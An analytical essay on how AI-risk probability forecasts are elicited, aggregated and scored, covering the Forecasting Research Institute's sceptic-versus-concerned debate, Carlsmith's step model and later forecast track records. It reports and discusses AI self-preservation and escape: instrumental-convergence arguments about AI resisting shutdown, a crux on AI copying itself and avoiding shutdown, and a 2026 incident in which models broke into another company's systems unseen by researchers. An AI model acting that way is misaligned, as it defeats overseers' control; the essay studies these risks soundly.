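A report should show the distribution of each group's answers on a logarithmic scale. If there is no room for a graph, it should give the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, along with the share of people who answered exactly zero. Readers can then see whether a median of 5% means that most people said about 5%, or that half said close to 0% and the rest said 30%.

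A summary should include the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds side by side, with an explanation of how zeros were handled. The choice of average doesn't matter much when the three are close, but a difference by a factor of 30 is itself an important result, which a margin of error around any one of them would not show.

Someone comparing expected deaths from several causes needs a single probability for each, although *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that policymakers don't have to ask experts for probabilities at all and recommends other ways to express uncertainty. For that comparison, the arithmetic mean of one clearly named group's estimates is the most defensible choice, because expected losses are proportional to the probability and nobody knows which forecasters are right. The median is better for describing what a typical member of the group thinks. The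 geometric mean of odds is mainly useful for checking how far the result depends on people who gave very low estimates, and a reviewer who makes it the headline figure should first find out whether those people meant them.

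## Finding out why forecasters disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an experiment in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI argued for two months over the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Averaging the two gives about 10%, which doesn't explain why they are so far apart. The paper quotes the participants at length, so readers can see each side's case in its own words.

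### The case for concern

One concerned participant thought the basic argument was simple. People are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

The worry about an AI's goals rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it keeps running, has more resources and faces less interference. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and that people can't write down exactly what they value, so developers have to train AI on imperfect stand-ins for those values. Training also rewards behaviour, so a system that has learned to act like a person in familiar situations may not think like one, and could act very differently in new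 situations.

On this view, a powerful AI with no hatred of people might still remove them because they could switch it off, or kill them as a side effect of using the Earth's land and energy for something else. Developers may get no second attempt, because an AI that had already taken control wouldn't let them correct it, but competition pushes them to go ahead anyway. As a precedent, these participants point to the arrival of humans, after which many large mammal species went extinct on most continents.

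### The sceptical case

Sceptics start from how much would have to happen by 2100. Someone would have to build an AI far beyond human ability, and that AI would have to acquire a goal that requires everyone's death, escape control and then kill everyone. New technology usually takes longer to spread than its inventors expect, and several sceptics thought a dangerous AI would need capable robots too. Killing everyone is also very hard, since people live in so many remote places.

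They also doubt that an AI would have a motive, because only a small share of the goals it might have would benefit from human extinction. One sceptic pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Deception and violence take resources and are risky, and an AI that wasn't yet superhuman would probably get caught. People would then react, and even imperfect guardrails can help a lot. One of the better arguments for this side came from a concerned participant, who said that if AI improves smoothly, any rogue system will be surrounded by others that are nearly as capable and have reasons to stop it.

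This stems from the sceptics' distrust of long arguments about the future, which they think events usually prove wrong. But they weren't complacent, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Each side's argument has a weakness. The cockroach comparison doesn't address the point about side effects, since humans have wiped out many species without trying to. Instrumental convergence implies only that power would be useful to an AI with almost any goal, not how likely a trained system is to pursue power without limit, as the sceptics said repeatedly.

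### Two months of organised argument

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The two groups debated on a private forum during April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists.

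In this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that for a million years kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless wouldn't count, so one participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to a takeover that people survive.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed their change to the growing prospect of regulation and public attention that spring, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. By the end, the concerned group's forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%, and the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2%.

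Changing the outcome to the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years brought the medians to 32% and 1%. So the groups weren't mainly disagreeing about whether a few people would survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding wasn't the main reason for the disagreement, because each group could list the other's best arguments. That seems mostly right. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

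### Searching for a question that would settle it

The organisers wanted "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four, one of which had a deadline of 2070.

To rank the questions, the organisers calculated how far each participant should expect the answer to move them. Suppose someone puts the catastrophe at *p* and the chance of a "yes" at *c*, and would change their forecast to *p*₁ after a "yes" and *p*₀ after a "no". The value of the question to them is

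*c* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*),

where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) measures the distance between two forecasts. Participants supplied *p*, *c* and *p*₁. The organisers worked out *p*₀, because a consistent person's forecasts must satisfy *p* = *c**p*₁ + (1 − *c*)*p*₀. For example, someone at 20% who gives a question a 35% chance of "yes", and would then go up to 28%, must go down to 15.7% after a "no". That question is worth about 2% as much to them as being told outright whether the catastrophe happens, and it would have ranked among the concerned group's best.

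The table gives median answers for six of the questions, which needn't fit together as one person's would.

| Question, with a 2030 deadline | Chance of "yes": concerned, sceptics | Concerned forecast after "yes", "no" | Sceptics' forecast after "yes", "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
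| The median superforecaster reaches 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts if alignment researchers became less worried, so the answer to that question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%. Some popular topics, such as faster US growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, were useless as cruxes because they made no difference to the median person on either side.

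The best question for narrowing the gap was about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the middle-ranking pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. A "yes" would widen their gap to about 30 percentage points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. They considered "no" much more likely, so on balance they should expect the gap to narrow, mainly because the concerned participant would lower their estimate after a "no".

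Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected narrowing for this pair at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives a narrowing of 1.0 points. The figures differ because Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the percentage using the logarithmic measure, then applied it to the gap in points.

The 5% figure is for one question, and nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprises at once, so it doesn't show that expectations about the next few years account for only 5% of the disagreement. Low forecasts also limit how much people can expect their forecasts to change. A consistent forecaster at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance that their forecast will ever rise to 1%, because otherwise it should already be higher.

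The answers were also unstable. One question asked whether AI would cause two escalating disasters. The concerned group's median forecast if the answer was yes was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour, when individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several lowered them within weeks because policymakers were paying attention. People's statements about what would change their minds are evidence about their reasoning, but they are poor predictors of what actually changes their minds.

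### The mathematics question

At least one of the 2030 questions appears to be settled. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

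The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem and part of Hilbert's eighth problem. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers must formally decide whether prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the solution, but a no seems very unlikely. Alpöge says that Claude often "outpaced" him, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

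Both groups had thought this unlikely, though the sceptics gave it twice the probability that the concerned group did. But by their own account it shouldn't change much, because it had no value for the median sceptic and little for the median concerned participant.

The reaction outside the experiment suggests that this is because people can agree completely about what happened and still disagree about what it means for the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would warn of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI also considers the opposite reading, that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

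### The next thousand years

The 40% and 30% mentioned earlier were the two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years, which also covered outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low wellbeing. The groups differed greatly in how they spread that risk over time.

| Median chance that AI brings about one of the bad outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
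| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group expects the danger to come soon and then mostly pass, whereas the sceptics expect it to build up over centuries. (The sceptics' medians add up to more than 100%, as medians can.)

The two groups disagree about what the danger is, as well as when it might come. Going by the medians for each outcome before 2100, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the sceptics'. Most of the sceptics' total is for futures in which people survive but live badly. The sceptics gave a 4% chance to people deliberately using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

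### Four disagreements inside one number

The gap between 0.12% and 20% combines several disagreements, and different evidence bears on each.

**What AI systems will be like.** The sceptics' median forecast for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% for the other group, a far larger gap than for most other outcomes. This is at least partly a factual dispute about the goals that trained systems develop. Experiments can help resolve it, and the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would.

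**How fast AI will progress.** Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the median date by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that progress in the physical world would be slow.

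The speed of AI progress probably isn't enough to explain the gap. In the institute's later expert panel, the forecast risk of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, while these two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about 170. Participants also disagreed about what fast progress would mean. Ten of the 22 said a year of more than 15% global economic growth by 2070 would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

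**How society will respond.** The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for reasons such as cost or coordinated decisions, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Sceptics thought visible harm would provoke a strong reaction, but the concerned group expected competition to weaken that reaction. News can shift this part of a forecast quickly. One concerned participant's forecast fell from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because a slowdown in AI research had come to seem more feasible.

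**How to treat an event without precedent.** Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI will end a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

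Forecasting questions about 2030 are unlikely to settle this last disagreement. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned side relies on long arguments because it is predicting a break with history and has to explain why. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter who has to make them. Researchers could check whether people who trust such arguments about AI also trust them on other subjects, and whether those people forecast well.

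### Disagreeing step by step

A reviewer can also find where forecasters disagree by breaking the forecast into steps. The best-known attempt is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 argument about power-seeking AI, the model used for the 1.6% estimate in the last section. Carlsmith estimates the probability that each of six steps happens by 2070, given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
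|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
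| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total from 5% to more than 10%. Reviewers who worked through the argument reached totals that differed from his by orders of magnitude. The totals furthest from his must be lower, since even 100% is only 20 times his original 5%.

Such gaps can come from moderate disagreement at every step or strong disagreement at a few. Halving all six of Carlsmith's numbers gives a total of 0.08%. If two people accept his first, second and last numbers, but one gives 90% to each of the three in the middle and the other gives 10%, their totals are 36% and 0.05%, which is further apart than the two groups in the experiment. The middle steps are about how hard safety is, whether AI seeks power, and whether people can stop it, which are much the same points on which those groups disagreed.

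Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages makes the final estimate too low. One reason is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks society is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful society has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous AI, and a 10% chance of losing control if it does. For a careless one, the chances are 80% and 60%. On average, the chance of release is 50% and the chance of losing control is 35%, which multiply to 17.5%. But a society that has released a dangerous AI is probably a careless one, so the chance of losing control after a release is actually 50%, and the right answer is 25%. The error can grow with more stages.

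One sceptic in the experiment answered a series of questions based on Carlsmith's steps, and the result was about a hundredth of the 0.2% they had given directly. They had deliberately kept the direct forecast high, partly because they thought 2100 was too far away to predict. The two methods can therefore give very different forecasts, but this result doesn't show which is more accurate.

As the last section showed, listing what must go right instead of what must go wrong can reverse the result. A concerned participant thought the two sides differed in just this way, and called the sceptics' habit "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Adding a second route to disaster also raises the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* has one route in which an AI that takes over has bad goals from the start, and another in which its goals are good at first but go wrong later and can't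 be corrected:

P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

*p*₁ is the chance that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, *p*₂ that it takes over, *p*₃ that its goals are bad from the start, and *p*₄ that good goals can't be corrected later. If each probability is 50%, the first route gives 12.5% and the second adds about 6%.

Defenders of splitting a forecast into steps reply that multiplying the probabilities is sound. If each number takes the earlier steps as given, the product is the correct probability for that route, and anyone who finds it too low can say which number to raise. Splitting a forecast can also inflate it, if the list leaves out a point at which people might have stopped the disaster. A single overall guess can be biased too, and its assumptions are hidden. These points seem to me to justify using steps, but not trusting the product. A reviewer should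 ask for both the steps and a direct estimate, and ask the respondent to explain any large difference.

Breaking a forecast into steps is useful even when the totals agree. In the two-route model, someone who gives every step a 50% chance gets a total of 19%. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, and who gives a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance that good goals can't be corrected, gets 20%. These two people would seem to agree in a survey, but the first is unsure whether such AI will ever exist, while the second is sure it will and thinks humans will probably stay in charge.

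### Tools and agents

Some experts may disagree because they picture different things when they think of AI. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers. The 111 who responded (about 10%) rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with technical terms.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. These are tendencies, and the clusters overlap. 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought those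 risks were overstated.

As mentioned in the last section, respondents who were less familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be less concerned, and several answers fit this pattern. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI that outperforms its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Some 63% of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, and those more familiar with it were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

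Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the survey as showing that disagreement results partly from exposure to safety arguments. The correlation between familiarity and concern can't show this, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the arguments. The same applies to the AI Impacts respondents who had thought more about AI risks. Someone who found the arguments silly would probably stop reading before learning the technical terms. A third factor could also produce both familiarity and concern, such as a taste for abstract reasoning or a job among people who often discuss AI risk.

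The correlation is also small. Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation), and much of that could come from a handful of safety researchers. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. They disagreed far more strongly than the other respondents with the claim that the risks are overstated. If they also scored 2.5 points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, which is plausible for people in that job, they could produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

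Field's survey included an experiment that could separate cause from effect. Each participant read one randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This is only weak evidence against the idea that exposure causes concern, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and 87 people got past that part of the survey, about 22 per passage.

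The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment are a better test of whether ignorance explains low forecasts. After two months of study they could explain instrumental convergence, but their median forecast had hardly changed. However, they aren't typical of AI researchers. The organisers picked them because their forecasts were still below 1% after months of debate in the earlier tournament, so anyone easily persuaded by the arguments would already have been excluded.

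A fairer trial would use AI researchers who haven't studied the question. Half of them, chosen at random, would spend several weeks reading material from both sides, and all of them would give a probability before the reading period, just after it and a year later.

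## Scoring the forecasts against later events

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe usually expect rapid improvement in AI and smaller kinds of damage to come first. Enough time has passed to check many forecasts about the speed of progress and a few about early damage. A forecast of extinction can't be checked in the same way, because no one would be left to score it if it came true. A forecaster can be right about speed and wrong about danger, or the reverse, so a reviewer should score these claims separately.

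### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament is especially useful here because the same people forecast both AI progress and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Three were about how well the best AI model would do by June 2025, one each on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

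| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The last column shows the probability the experts gave to each actual outcome, divided by the probability the superforecasters gave it. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect a large improvement in language models' reasoning. If they were independent, the ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Given the shared cause, a fair combined ratio is probably closer to 3 than to 65.

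The Olympiad result deserves even less weight because the question asked for a year, so it could only resolve early if AI won. If AI had kept failing, the question would still be open, and nobody would have credited the superforecasters for their caution. Scoring such questions before their deadlines favours people who expected things to happen soon. The three test-score questions avoid this problem because they had a fixed date.

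The experts' lead on AI questions disappears when all the resolved questions are counted. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

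Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. But participants did far better than educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about another standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

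### Dates for machines that can do everything

The dates researchers forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are many years away, but successive surveys show how much those forecasts have changed. The table uses dates from Portfolio's report on the AI Impacts series.

| Survey | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
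| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed most between 2022 and 2023, when it moved 12 years earlier (13 in the comparison by Grace and colleagues). The forecast for full automation of every job moved from 2116 in 2023 to 2098 in 2024, which is still 56 years later than the HLMI forecast. All these dates assume that science continues without major disruption (AI Impacts, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022).

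The pooled dates also depend on the analyst's judgement. Respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn these into one date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and both steps involve choices. Those choices could explain a difference of a year or two between surveys, but they can't easily explain a shift of 12 years if the team treated both surveys alike.

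People have long suspected that forecasts always put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls this "moving horizon" bias and warns that the evidence for it comes from a limited data set. The two latest survey answers, 24 and 18 years, both fall in that range. But the number of years has fallen in every survey, whereas this bias alone would keep it constant and make the predicted date later each time. If the next few surveys all put HLMI 18 years away, the case for the bias will look much stronger.

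Revisions can reveal a bias before a forecast comes due. Forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) makes this point about well-known individual forecasters. Their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026, which looks more like a reaction to news than a steady bias. The three revisions in the AI Impacts series all went the same way. That would happen by chance one time in four, so their direction is weak evidence of bias unless their size is also considered.

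The expert panel's update, published in June 2026, compares the same people's answers over nine months. The median expert forecast AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, on the condition that AGI arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked again how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much, which closed roughly half of the gap between the groups.

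One of the panel's forecasts already looked likely to be too low before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

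### How mathematics overtook the forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, as Understanding AI recounts.

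A forecast of 60% by 2040 looks fairly good for something that happened, but less good given how early it happened. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, their forecast implied only about a 7% chance by the date of the Riemann proof, and many of them presumably put most of their 60% in the 2030s. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem of this kind.

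That figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel, had given his own estimate of 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas might be bigger.

The panel also underestimated progress on problems with known answers. FrontierMath is a set of questions that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. According to Todd, the best score was already 94% in September 2026.

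Mathematicians were surprised too. In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford University told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even this weaker result proved in his lifetime.

### Who was too slow

Todd compared 18 months of events with forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

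Three of Todd's five formal forecasts landed within the range he gave, and two were much too slow. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This is a sensible hedge, but it guarantees an underestimate if the fast trend continues and an overestimate if it doesn't, so one period of fast progress can't show that the method was bad.

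His review is informal, he picked the comparisons, and he had argued since early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But the review is evidence against his own numbers as well as other people's, and results from the tournament and the panel support the same conclusion.

The review also covers *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Todd cites an estimate from its authors that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places 30 months after its start would take 33 to 43 months. Earnings were ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the team's expected dates have since become slightly earlier.

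These results don't show how well the same forecasters will do on events decades away. They also concern what AI can do and how much companies sell, which are easier to predict than the effects on everyone else. Todd and most other forecasters expected little change in economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly correct, which makes the lack of disruption "even more puzzling". Treating rapid improvement and disruption as a single prediction would credit those people with forecasting a transformation that hasn't happened.

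### Warning signs

Scored forecasts about danger are much rarer. The best set comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, which surveyed 421 people online about what would happen in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

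| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on hacking-contest tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
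| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | 30% chance | Yes |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The three questions about OpenAI's risk levels come closest here to a test of warning signs. The median forecasts had Brier penalties of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of about 0.26. Even these forecasters, who were more worried than almost any other group in this record, did no better on danger levels than if they had answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25, and their largest error was an underestimate.

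However, OpenAI sets these levels itself, and partway through the year it dropped a fourth category, on AI's ability to persuade people. A "high" level for biological risk means that a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, not that anyone has used it that way. In the same survey, the people with the earliest HLMI dates did about as well as the rest, so the results give no reason to trust them more.

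Experts in another study also underestimated biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) consulted 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about AI and human-caused epidemics. Most of the experts expected AI to cross one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

In summer 2026 the evidence began to come from incidents rather than ratings. OpenAI disclosed in late July that, during a test, its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. According to insider.gr, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

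Concerned researchers had long warned that AI systems would do things their developers neither intended nor noticed, and these breaches are clear examples. The closest dated forecast, from the two-month debate, is on whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. Breaking into a company isn't enough for a "yes", but it should surprise the sceptics more than the concerned group. Even a "yes" would have moved the sceptics' forecast of catastrophe only to 1%, so the breaches alone shouldn't bring the two sides into agreement.

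The sceptics' prediction that visible harm would provoke a strong reaction also has some support. Within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure, its chief executive had told staff he was open to slowing down, and the head of Anthropic had publicly called for slower development. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* mentions that senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the breach. These statements and questions fall well short of enforceable limits, so the concerned group can still argue that competition will outweigh these reactions.

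The dispute then turns to how a system that can hack computers could kill everyone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that the temperature, order and surroundings of each step have to be right, and that if making viruses were simple, designing drugs would be easy. The breaches took place entirely on computers, so they provide little evidence for either position.

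Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove. Forecasts of smaller catastrophes come closer to that standard. The 272 experts in the Delphi study judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) defines such a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

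If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one such catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap a great deal, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, so the experts' forecasts don't imply a probability that high. Still, five years without such a catastrophe would be some evidence against their forecasts. The first two parts of the definition will be fairly easy to check in 2030, but people will probably argue about the third.

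### Predictions that have expired

The deadlines for some predictions of superintelligence have already passed. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. The American writer Vernor Vinge predicted in "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

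In his best-known failed forecast, Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that computers would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, and that the profession would disappear. Radiologists are still at work. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), from the conservative American outlet Townhall, quotes his explanation from a June 2026 interview. He said that cheaper scans had led hospitals to do more of them, which he hadn't considered, and that he had based his idea of the profession on one former student, who "didn't particularly like people" and did nothing but interpret scans.

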